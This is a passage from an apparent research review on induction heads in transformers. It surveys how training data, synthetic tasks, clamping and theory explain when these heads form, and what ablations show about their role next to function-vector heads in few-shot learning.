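For induction heads to form, copying from earlier in the text must also help predict the next token. Aoyama and colleagues distinguish two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 4/10. Two of those four are followed by the same token as before (A by B, and E by F), so the reliability is 2/4.

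The researchers generated artificial text from the statistics of real token pairs, set frequency and reliability to chosen values in the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 two-layer models on it. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 50%, but not when these values were swapped, even though the text contained the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense because the text with swapped values offers many chances to copy the earlier continuation, but copying is wrong nine times out of ten.

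Repetition had a different effect from batch size and context length. The researchers varied the proportion of real texts that contained repeated pairs and kept the other settings fixed. This changed how steeply the prefix-matching score rose but did not significantly change when the rise began.

Results on the artificial text do not give a reliability threshold for real language. No model trained on the artificial text formed induction heads at a reliability of 10%, but models trained on real web text cut into 64-token pieces did form them, even though that text averages only about 7%. A likely reason is that the artificial text has the same rate of repetition throughout, while some real documents repeat themselves far more than the average. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) found that highly repetitive samples, such as LaTeX and XML code, sped up the formation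 of induction heads in Pythia models. However, the heads' scores still rose when they excluded a random 95% of samples from the weight updates.

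## Induction heads in small synthetic tasks

In a synthetic task, researchers write the rule that generates the text, so they can calculate the ideal prediction and the predictions of cruder methods, and compare a model with all of them throughout training. Nobody knows the best possible prediction for the next word of a web page, so a language model's loss on web text can't show how close the model is to that prediction or what method it uses.

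### Counting symbols, then pairs

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only Transformers on Markov chains, sequences where the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. The chains had two or three symbols. They drew a new table of probabilities at random for every sequence, so memorising a table would not help and the model had to estimate it from the sequence itself.

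Suppose the text so far is "a b a a b a". A model that ignores the text would assign probability 1/2 to b coming next. One that counts single symbols would assign 2/6, or 1/3. One that looks at what followed each earlier a would assign 2/3, because those symbols were b, a and b.

The ideal prediction is a bit more cautious, because three cases are not much evidence. If all tables are equally likely in advance, it adds one imaginary case, called a pseudo-count, for each symbol:

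$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is how often $j$ has followed $i$, $N_i$ is how often any symbol has followed $i$, and $k$ is the number of symbols. In the example, the probability of b is $(2+1)/(3+2) = 3/5$. (The formula ignores a little information in the very first symbol, which stops mattering in long texts.)

The models went through these methods in order. Their predictions were uniform at first, and then the loss fell quickly to about the level of single-symbol counting. After a long plateau, it fell again to close to the ideal. By then their attention patterns were those of a statistical induction head, which averages over the symbols that followed earlier copies of the current one. In one-layer models, the loss never fell a second time.

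Counting single symbols seems to slow the model's learning. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where single-symbol counts carry no information, the models learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. They also trained models on sequences where each symbol depends on the previous two. Models with three heads per layer went through four stages, ending with predictions based on counts of triples, while models with one head per layer did no better than predictions based on counts of pairs.

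### Blending exact and partial matches

Exact matches become rarer when the next symbol depends on more of the preceding ones. With five symbols and a dependence on the previous two, there are 25 possible contexts, so a text of 64 symbols contains each of them fewer than three times on average. Designers of the n-gram language models that preceded neural networks handled the same problem by smoothing, or adjusting the raw counts to allow for sparse data. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) shows that induction heads can also perform smoothing.

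In their construction, the first layer has one head for each of the $k$ previous symbols that matter. These heads copy the symbol one step back, two steps back and so on. A second-layer head then compares the last $k$ symbols of the text with the $k$ symbols before each earlier position. Agreement at distance $r$ adds $\beta_r$ to the attention score, so after softmax the weight on position $j$ is

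$$A_j \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{r\,\in\,\text{matches}} \beta_r\Big)$$

If the $\beta_r$ are very large, only exact matches contribute and the head does plain counting. If they are moderate, partial matches also contribute, and even positions with no match have some effect.

In "a b a a b a" with $k=1$, five symbols have a predecessor. Three of them follow an a (b, a and b) and two follow a b (a and a). Suppose $e^{\beta}=6$, so that a match counts six times as much as a non-match. Then

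$$P(b) = \frac{6\cdot 2}{6\cdot 3 + 2} = \frac{12}{20} = \frac{3}{5}$$

This happens to equal the ideal prediction for this text. It also equals three quarters of the pair estimate (2/3) plus one quarter of the single-symbol estimate (2/5 when the first symbol is left out).

Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classic technique for n-gram models, also mixes estimates from longer and shorter contexts, but in fixed proportions, while the induction head's proportions depend on the text. If *a* had never occurred before, the head would have no matches and rely entirely on single-symbol counts. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing also shortens a context only by dropping its oldest symbols, whereas the induction head can use a position where the older symbol matches and the more recent one doesn't.

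A start token gives the head another way to smooth. In the construction, its vector is an even mixture of all the symbols, and its attention score is the same for every text. If the head ignores non-matches and gives the start token twice the weight of a match, the symbol b gets 2 from matches and 1 from the start token, out of a total of 5. This is again 3/5, but now the head reproduces the ideal formula exactly for any text with two symbols.

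D'Angelo and colleagues trained models on chains of five symbols in which each symbol depended on the previous two. When the probabilities for different contexts were unrelated, pseudo-counts were the ideal method. Models with a start token divided their attention between it and the exact matches, while models without one spread their attention over partial matches. Both came close to the ideal. In another set of chains, contexts that shared their most recent symbol tended to have similar continuations. On these chains, even models with a start token used partial matches, and they gave more weight to a match on the most recent symbol. A hand-built model with two trainable numbers predicted about as well as the fully trained models, and all of them beat every fixed pseudo-count tested.

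A standard Transformer with MLPs and layer normalisation developed the same attention patterns, which is good evidence that partial matching doesn't depend on a simplified architecture. Redwood Research's exact-match rule missed a quarter of the attention pattern's effect in a small language model. Partial matching could account for some of that quarter, although nobody has tested this. The start-token result is less likely to carry over to language models, because the researchers fixed that token's vector as an even mixture. In the 2021 language model, induction heads that attended to the start token did nothing.

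### Why the loss falls off a cliff

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) uses a task closer to few-shot prompting. Each sequence contains eight labelled items followed by a target item, and at least one of the eight belongs to the target's class. The items are random vectors grouped into classes, and there are 32 possible labels. A network can label the target by memorising the label of each class, or by finding the matching item in the sequence and copying its label. To encourage copying, Reddy included sequences with new classes and randomly assigned labels.

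The network, which had two attention layers and a classifier on top, improved slowly and then jumped to perfect accuracy as the induction head formed. In the slow phase, it learned to pick one of the eight labels in the text at random, which raised accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8.

Reddy explains the jump with a model of the loss that has only three adjustable numbers. In the notation used here, $p$ is the strength of previous-token attention in the first layer, $m$ is the strength of matching in the second, and $r$ is how strongly the classifier responds to the label it receives. With $N$ pairs in the text and $L$ possible labels,

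$$\text{loss} = \ln\!\big(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\big)$$

$$z = r\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad z' = r\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+N}$$

Here $z$ is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the text, and $z'$ is its lead over the labels that are absent. $m$, $p$ and $r$ all start at zero, which gives a loss of $\ln 32$, or about 3.47. At first only changing $r$ can lower the loss, because $m$ is multiplied by $r$ and $p$ is multiplied by $m$. In this slow phase, $z'$ rises as $r$ grows while $z$ stays at zero, so the loss falls towards $\ln 8$, or about 2.08. Once $r$ is large enough, a small increase in $m$ lowers the loss, and increasing $p$ then lowers it too. The exponentials amplify both effects, and the loss drops steeply.

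The slow phase is absent if there are only eight possible labels and each text contains all of them, because picking a label from the text at random then gains nothing. In the equations, the slope in $r$ is then zero at the start as well. Reddy trained the simplified induction head with a full classifier under these conditions. Only two of six runs found the in-context solution, and the other four got stuck at a worse one. Six runs are not many, but the failures are what one would expect from the equations.

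Random guessing helps in Reddy's task, probably because it trains the classifier, which the final circuit also needs. In the Markov task, however, single-symbol counting delays learning. Edelman and colleagues' analysis of a simplified model suggests that it pulls the first layer's attention towards the current symbol, when the layer needs to attend to the previous one.

### Fixing part of the circuit during training

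*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) introduced a technique called clamping to find out which parts of the circuit have to develop together. Clamping holds an internal value at what a finished circuit would produce, from the first training step onwards, while the rest of the model learns.

In one task, each text contains two labelled handwritten characters, then repeats one of them, and the model must predict its label. The labels are random in every text, so memorising them doesn't help. A two-layer attention-only Transformer first learned to guess between the two labels in the text, and after a plateau its accuracy jumped from 50% to 99.99%.

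A toy example shows why such a jump might occur. Suppose a model has to learn three numbers whose product should be 1, and its loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then pushes $a$ upwards with a force of $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the force is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are fixed at 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as strong. Without clamping, the three numbers grow very slowly until they are large enough to speed each other up. With two of them clamped, the third improves quickly and smoothly. (Singh and colleagues use vectors instead of single numbers, but the principle is the same.)

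They then clamped parts of a real model, restricted to its strongest induction head:

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention pattern | Everything else | Similar drop |
| Whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
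| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the abrupt change comes from three interacting subcircuits. One carries information forward from the previous token, one matches the query to that information, and one copies the label to the output. Earlier work had focused on matching and often treated copying as easy. But when there were more possible labels, the model took much longer to learn copying, while the time it took to learn matching did not increase. With more classes of character, the opposite happened. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models, but they did not test this.

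The model also had more induction heads than it needed. Its strongest head could reach about 98% accuracy alone, and the remaining heads could reach about the same without it. When the researchers trained models with only one active head in the second layer, every head learned the task, but later than the full model did, so the extra heads seem to speed up learning.

### Which part forms first

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues also worked out the order in which the parts of the circuit form. Their simplified two-layer model starts with all its weights at zero and learns a task like Reddy's. They prove that if rotating the vectors for items, labels and positions leaves the data distribution unchanged, training can move the weights in only 19 directions, however large the model is. In experiments, three of these directions accounted for the finished circuit, and models restricted to those three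 learned slightly faster than models with all 19.

Under further assumptions, Muşat and colleagues prove that the output step forms first, followed by matching and then previous-token attention. The output step can start early because even uniform attention retrieves an average that includes the right label. Uniform attention in the first layer also carries a little information about each item to its label, which is enough for matching to begin. After that, the gradient strongly favors attending to the previous token.

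Reddy's equations have the same order, and so does Edelman and colleagues' simplified Markov model, in which the second layer starts learning before the first. Their evidence for this order in actual Transformers is less clear. However, they also used their theory to predict that the first layer would temporarily favour looking back an odd number of symbols (one, three, five and so on), although only one step back is useful. They found this unusual pattern in Transformers they trained, so the simplified model captures something about how Transformers learn.

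### A Bayesian theory of the previous-token head

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analyse the previous-token step by itself, using a single attention head that has to output the previous token at every position in a random sequence. They calculate which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a preference for small weights, rather than following training step by step.

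The symmetry of the task leaves two competing attention patterns, even attention to the whole sequence and attention to the previous token. With ordinary softmax attention, each can be a local optimum. In the main example, which pattern is better changes at about 300 training sequences, and the predicted pattern jumps from one to the other. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, as when water boils. Without softmax, the head at first ignores the context, then begins to average over it at about 23 sequences, and copying takes over gradually at around 320.

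The theory also predicts how much data is needed. For sequences of length $L$ and a vocabulary of size $V$, the threshold with softmax grows roughly as $L\ln^2 L$. Without softmax, the point at which copying takes over grows roughly as $L^{3/2}V^{1/2}$. Networks trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, closely matched the predictions.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that, as the training set grows, copying appears in a softmax model without any earlier sign. Each point on their curves is a separately trained model, so a jump between models doesn't rule out gradual progress within one training run. Their result is therefore consistent with that of Singh and colleagues, who found smooth learning over time once they had clamped enough of the circuit. The derivation assumes very wide embeddings and strong regularisation, and the task involves no second layer, so the derivation cannot predict when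 a complete induction head will form.

### A different circuit that needs MLPs

All the circuits above consist mainly of attention heads. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained standard two-layer Transformers, with MLPs, on Markov chains with ten symbols. They generated each text from one of a fixed set of $K$ chains instead of drawing a new chain every time. The model can therefore also identify which chain produced the text and recall that chain's probabilities, which takes less context than estimating them from scratch.

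With fewer than about 94 chains, the models memorised them. With more, they formed a statistical induction head and could predict chains they had never seen. If there were fewer than roughly 7,000 chains (an extrapolated figure), however, long enough training replaced the induction head with memorisation. With more chains than that, the models apparently lacked the capacity to store them.

To trace the circuits, the researchers replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. In the induction circuit, the second layer's queries, keys and values mostly came through the first MLP, even though an induction head doesn't need an MLP. A composition score calculated from attention weights alone would leave out that route, which is a good reason not to rely on such scores in models with MLPs.

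The memorising circuit does need its MLPs:

1. The first attention layer brings in the previous symbol.
2. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a code.
3. The second attention layer averages these codes over the whole text. The result, called a task vector, identifies the chain.
4. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current symbol to predict the next one.

The code in step 2 has to be nonlinear. If the code for a pair were just a vector for its first symbol plus a vector for its second, the texts "a a b b a" and "a b a b a" would have identical averages, and the model could not distinguish them by their pairs. The two texts contain different pairs, but in both texts a and b each come first in two pairs and second in two pairs.

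Gibson and colleagues confirmed the task vector's role by patching it from a text generated by one chain into a text generated by another. The model then predicted with the first chain's probabilities. They also showed that the threshold of 94 chains depends on how fast the model learns one circuit relative to the other. Slowing the induction circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the second MLP the chain's identity raised it about tenfold.

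A simplified version of the memorising circuit, with no induction head, could also predict new chains almost ideally. It needed a wide variety of training chains and a task vector of about 100 dimensions, enough to hold a full ten-by-ten table. So even perfect use of pair counts from the context doesn't prove that a model has an induction head.

The task vector resembles the output of Pythia's function-vector heads. Those heads formed after the induction heads, just as memorisation came after induction in the small models for intermediate numbers of chains. The parallel is loose, because Pythia's induction heads mostly remained, while the induction circuit in the small models was replaced.

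### Comparing the results with language models

The idea that an abrupt change can follow gradual progress seems to apply to language models too. Chen and colleagues found that the training samples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training, even though the heads' scores rose abruptly. When they moved influential samples from earlier and later periods into the window where the heads emerge, all of these worked better than random samples. The abrupt rise therefore doesn't seem to need special data at the right moment, which fits a circuit whose parts develop for some time before they work together. The experiment doesn't show that those parts are the three that Singh and colleagues identified.

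Predictions about timing carry over much less well. Gibson and colleagues calculated how long a simplified model stays on the plateau when the number of chains is very large. Previous-token attention and matching mostly help only in combination, so the gradient there is close to zero, but two small statistical biases point it in the right direction. One is that in a random chain, the next symbol is slightly more likely than usual to match the one before the current symbol, so attending to the previous symbol helps a little. As the researchers' theory predicts, removing this bias made previous-token attention grow with the square of training time instead of linearly.

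According to this theory, the plateau lasts for a time proportional to $N/(\ln N)^2$ when a model trains on every position of a text of length $N$. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 symbols would make it about 1.65 times as long. In Muşat and colleagues' task, doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the time. Yet by Aoyama and colleagues' formula for language models, doubling the context length reduces the number of updates by about 35%.

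A likely reason for the opposite result is that both theories use the average gradient over all possible texts, while a real update uses a small sample, which longer texts make larger and less noisy. Longer passages of natural text also contain more repeated phrases to learn from. Gibson and colleagues found that other optimisers and position encodings have effects that their theory does not cover.

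In Reddy's task, how often each class appears affects whether the network memorises or copies. If a few classes are very common and many are rare, roughly as with words in a language, the network can memorise the common classes and still read the others from context. In Aoyama and colleagues' artificial text, however, the overall distribution of token frequencies seemed to affect the formation of induction heads only in borderline cases. Literal copying therefore seems to depend less on these frequencies than choosing between memory and context does. Aoyama and colleagues also point out that models in the Markov task are trained on a completely new distribution in every batch, whereas language models are not. Most of what a language model learns about word pairs holds across documents, so it can reduce its loss a great deal without copying anything.

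## What happens when heads are removed from trained models

Training curves show that induction heads and in-context learning appear together, but they don't show whether the trained model needs the heads. Researchers test this by removing heads and measuring how in-context learning changes. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 of these ablations, all on their small models, and consider them by far their strongest evidence for the cases the ablations cover. Later researchers removed heads from much larger models, and their results depended heavily on how they measured in-context learning.

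### One head at a time, with the attention patterns fixed

The 2022 experiments removed a single head from a saved snapshot of a model and measured the loss on 10,000 texts. Each ablation took two runs:

1. The researchers ran the model normally and saved every attention pattern.
2. They ran it again with those patterns fixed and replaced one head's output with zeros.

In the second run, the head's output no longer reaches the logits, either directly or through the values of later heads. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the measured effect excludes anything the head contributes to later queries and keys, as in the 2021 experiment on virtual heads.

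Ablating heads while keeping attention patterns fixed understates the previous-token head's role in the induction circuit. That head mainly supplies the keys that the induction head matches against. In a full ablation, where the model recomputes its attention patterns, removing the previous-token head would also disable the induction head, so both would look essential. With the patterns fixed, the induction head still attends to the right token after the previous-token head is removed. The method therefore attributes the copying mostly to the induction head and little of it to the previous-token head.

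Fixing the attention patterns also makes the results easier to interpret in attention-only models, because removing a head then subtracts exactly the terms that pass through it in the path expansion, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. The direct path depends only on the current token, so everything the model gains from earlier text must come from heads.

From the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference in the small attention-only models. The researchers also measured how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed during the phase change and how it changed when a head was removed. Removing an induction head tended to change these losses in the opposite direction from the phase change, so it partly undid what the model had learned during that period.

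Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or context, so when it loses some general knowledge, context can help more. For example, if removing a head raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.2 nats at token 50 and from 2.6 to 2.7 at token 500, the model is worse at both positions, but the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.5.

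A few heads don't fit the pattern. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that is not an induction head develops in the second half of training, and removing it also has an effect similar to reversing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads shifts the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing the others. The researchers list both as unexplained.

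### Why MLPs make the evidence weaker

In a model with MLPs, the logits are not a simple sum of contributions from heads. Heads and neurons can also produce in-context learning together, and Olsson and colleagues describe two ways an ablation could then mislead. Removing a head might shift the input to some neurons enough to break them, even if the head was doing nothing useful there. Or an MLP might rely on two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so removing just one seems harmless.

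In attention-only models too, removing one head can understate its importance if other heads have similar functions, because the last normalisation step rescales the remaining output. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models, but considered the evidence only suggestive for models with MLPs.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* includes no ablations of its full-scale models because they would have taken too much compute. The number of heads grows roughly as $N^{0.33}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, and the compute needed to test each head grows as $N$, so the total grows as $N^{1.33}$. Testing every head in a model 1,000 times as large would take about 10,000 times as much compute.

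### Few-shot accuracy in larger models

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) avoided this computation by estimating each head's importance from gradients. They studied OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. Their score multiplies a head's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, which approximates how much the loss would change if the output were zero. They then removed the least important heads, 10% at a time, and tested the model on 14 tasks with zero, one or five examples. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads had been removed.

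Bansal and colleagues also gave every head a prefix-matching score and tracked how much of the model's total score remained as they removed heads, starting with the least important. The total began to fall steeply only after 40% of the heads were gone, so the heads that matter for these tasks include most of those that do prefix matching. The total copying score, by contrast, fell steadily from the start, so even unimportant heads copy.

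This is evidence of overlap, but it doesn't show what induction heads contribute, because the researchers never removed those heads on their own. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed them in two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B) with their averages over ordinary text. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

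Some of the tasks used arbitrary labels, so that the model had to rely on its prompt. In the repetition task, the model labels four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeat a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they are random. In a word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". With ten examples, accuracy was as follows (guessing gives about 50%):

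| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

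On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much giving a model ten examples improved its accuracy over giving it none. On a test of whether sentences are subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads from Llama-3-8B cut this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for removing random heads. But on a hate-speech test, removing the induction heads did not reduce the benefit much more than removing random heads did.

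They also left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that the induction algorithm needs. Each token could no longer attend to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier, so at the final colon a head could not attend to the labels that came after previous colons. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with the top 1% of heads removed. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the top 3% reduced accuracy on the repetition task to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when those heads were removed. This may be because a blocked head has to attend to something else and may then add misleading information, whereas a head replaced by its average adds nothing specific to the text.

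The blocking experiment is good evidence that these heads depend on attending to the earlier labels, but it does not establish how they use those labels. A head could copy a label to the output, as an induction head does, or use the labels to infer the task.

### Heads that carry a summary of the task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found heads that seem to recognise the task from the examples in a prompt. Suppose a prompt gives several pairs of opposites and then the word "big". To answer "small", the model has to recognise that the task is to find opposites, and it can't copy the answer because "small" doesn't appear in the prompt.

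To find heads that carry this information, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the task. The head's function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer:

$$S_{\mathrm{FV}}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

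Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a^{\,t}$ is head $a$'s average output on intact prompts for task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the correct answer $y$. If the model gives "small" a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the score for that prompt is 0.06. The final score is the average over many prompts and tasks. Because this method patches activations from intact prompts into a corrupted one, a high score doesn't show that the model needs the head.

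Adding up the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a function vector for the task. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues added the vector from ten heads to the residual stream at layer 9. Across six tasks, this raised accuracy on prompts with no examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only questions that the model answers correctly with ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was a word followed by "means", the model continued with the word's opposite 55.2% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

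The vector had much less effect when the researchers added it at a late layer, which suggests that it triggers a computation in the layers that follow. At the end of the prompt, the ten heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples. This looks like the attention of an induction head, but not all ten show the same pattern on other repeated text.

Function-vector heads are rare. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that most heads score close to zero, and that patching from open-ended questions into multiple-choice ones yields the same high-scoring heads.

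### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

If a head has both a high prefix-matching score and a high function-vector score, removing it doesn't show which ability the model relied on. Yin and Steinhardt tried to separate the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models of different sizes, and Llama 2 7B. They gave each head a function-vector score and an induction score, which is a version of the prefix-matching score.

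They first compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the 12 models, the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was between 5 and 15%. But the groups are small. In Pythia 6.9B, each has about 20 of the model's 1,024 heads, and two random groups of that size would usually not overlap. In most models, the average function-vector head also ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the average induction head ranked about as high on function-vector score. The two kinds of head are distinct, but their scores are correlated.

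In their main experiment, Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing the heads' outputs with averages. They scored heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples in each prompt. They ran the experiment with and without a control for the correlation between induction and function-vector scores. In the controlled version, they removed the heads with the highest induction scores but skipped any in the top 2% by function-vector score. When removing function-vector heads, they skipped any in the top 2% by induction score.

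Without the control, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, in line with Crosbie and Shutova's results. Removing function-vector heads reduced it even more. With the control, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the gap between the two grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had similar effects. Replacing a head's output with zeros or another head's output, instead of an average, led to the same conclusions.

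The comparison is a bit uneven because Yin and Steinhardt chose the function-vector heads for their effect on prompts with ten examples and the induction heads for their attention on random tokens, then tested both on prompts with ten examples. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing prevents the most obvious circularity, but we should still expect the function-vector heads to have an advantage. The comparison between induction heads and random heads avoids this problem and is more striking, because prefix matching alone apparently makes a head barely more useful than average for these tasks.

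The control also exempts only the top 2% of heads by induction score from removal. Many of the removed function-vector heads probably had fairly high induction scores too, so the experiment doesn't rule out that some form of induction contributes to what those heads do.

### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the controlled ablations using the token-loss difference and got a different ranking. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads.

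Yin and Steinhardt attribute the apparent conflict with the 2022 paper mainly to the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues used the token-loss difference, for which induction heads do matter. They were careful to define in-context learning that way, but many readers took the conclusion to apply to few-shot learning. The other two reasons Yin and Steinhardt give are that earlier experiments did not separate the two kinds of head and that some used only small models.

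It makes sense that copying helps more with predicting later tokens in ordinary text than with few-shot tasks. A name or phrase at token 500 has had far more chances to appear earlier than one at token 50. In many of the few-shot tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, the correct answer never appears in the prompt, so literal copying can't produce it.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examines the token-loss difference in more detail, comparing an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more. Beyond the first few tokens of a text, function-vector heads mattered more for early predictions, but in two of the models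 induction heads eventually became more important further into the text.

The token-loss difference can hide the effect of removing function-vector heads. Suppose that removing them raises the loss by 0.2 nats at both token 50 and token 500. The difference in loss between the two positions stays the same, even though the model has become noticeably worse. If removing induction heads instead raises the loss by 0.05 nats at token 50 and 0.2 at token 500, the difference falls by 0.15.

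The results for the smallest models are still hard to reconcile with those of Olsson and colleagues, who found in 2022 that removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference in small models with MLPs. Any of several differences in method could explain this. Yin and Steinhardt removed groups of heads instead of one at a time, let the later attention patterns change, and kept the heads with the highest function-vector scores. The 2022 experiments also showed that removing other heads can raise the token-loss difference, which complicates any comparison with random heads.

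Crosbie and Shutova's results are harder to reconcile, since they measured accuracy in large models and found big effects. Yin and Steinhardt's explanation is that some of the removed heads were also function-vector heads. The choice of tasks may also explain the effects. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" are always in the prompt, so a head that finds a similar example and copies its label can answer directly. Applying Yin and Steinhardt's control to Crosbie and Shutova's tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

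Part of the disagreement is about what counts as induction. The 2022 hypothesis included heads that match the current item to a similar earlier one and produce something similar to what followed it. A head that reads the answers in a list of opposites and passes on a summary of the task could be seen as a very abstract version of this. Yin and Steinhardt's result is evidence against the narrower claim that heads with high scores on repeated random tokens drive few-shot learning in larger models.

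### From induction head to function-vector head

The two kinds of head are also related through training. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through the Pythia snapshots and found that many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on, comparable to those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell gradually as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

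They offer two possible explanations as conjectures. In the one they favour, a model first learns induction, which makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn, and some heads then abandon induction because the new mechanism works better. This fits the findings that function-vector heads appear much later in training than induction heads and tend to be in slightly deeper layers. But it doesn't explain why some function-vector heads have low induction scores throughout training.

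Alternatively, the heads may have kept performing induction while adding other functions, which spread their attention over more positions and lowered their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt think this is hard to reconcile with their ablations. If few-shot learning depended on combining induction with another function, removing function-vector heads without high induction scores should reduce few-shot performance less than it does.

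Neither the ablations nor the training curves show that a model needs induction heads to develop function-vector heads. The early induction scores could arise just because both kinds of head have to attend to earlier tokens that resemble the current situation. Testing for this dependence requires interfering with induction during training, for example by computing the loss without the tokens that copying would predict.

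### What removing heads can miss

When researchers remove a head, other heads can compensate for it. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) measured the probability that a model recalling a list would follow one item with the next item in the list. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this probability was 0.98 with no heads removed. Removing one induction head made little difference, and the effect was clearly different from that of removing random heads only when about ten were removed. Removing 50 induction heads lowered the probability to 0.28, compared with 0.90 for 50 random heads. Removing heads only one at a time would have suggested that induction heads hardly matter for this task.

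Compensation also limits what we can conclude from Yin and Steinhardt's control, in which they removed the induction heads but left the strongest function-vector heads in place. The small loss of accuracy shows that the model can do these tasks without the induction heads. The induction heads may still contribute in the intact model, because the remaining heads may have compensated for their removal.

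Removing a whole group of heads can understate what the helpful ones do, because other heads in the group may have the opposite effect. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examined three Pythia models, selected heads that respond to the labels in the examples, and found that some of these heads push against the correct answer. Setting the outputs of the opposing heads to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task.

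Heads also depend on each other's output. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studied artificial sequences in which a hidden context determines which token follows which. The researchers identified "context matching heads", whose output reveals the hidden context, and set that output to zero. The models' predictions became much less accurate, and so did their induction heads' attention. Some of the lost prediction accuracy may therefore have come from induction heads attending to the wrong tokens. Holding the attention patterns fixed, as in the 2022 experiments, would show how much accuracy is lost when the induction heads still attend to the right tokens.

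## What happens when training is changed to help or hinder copying

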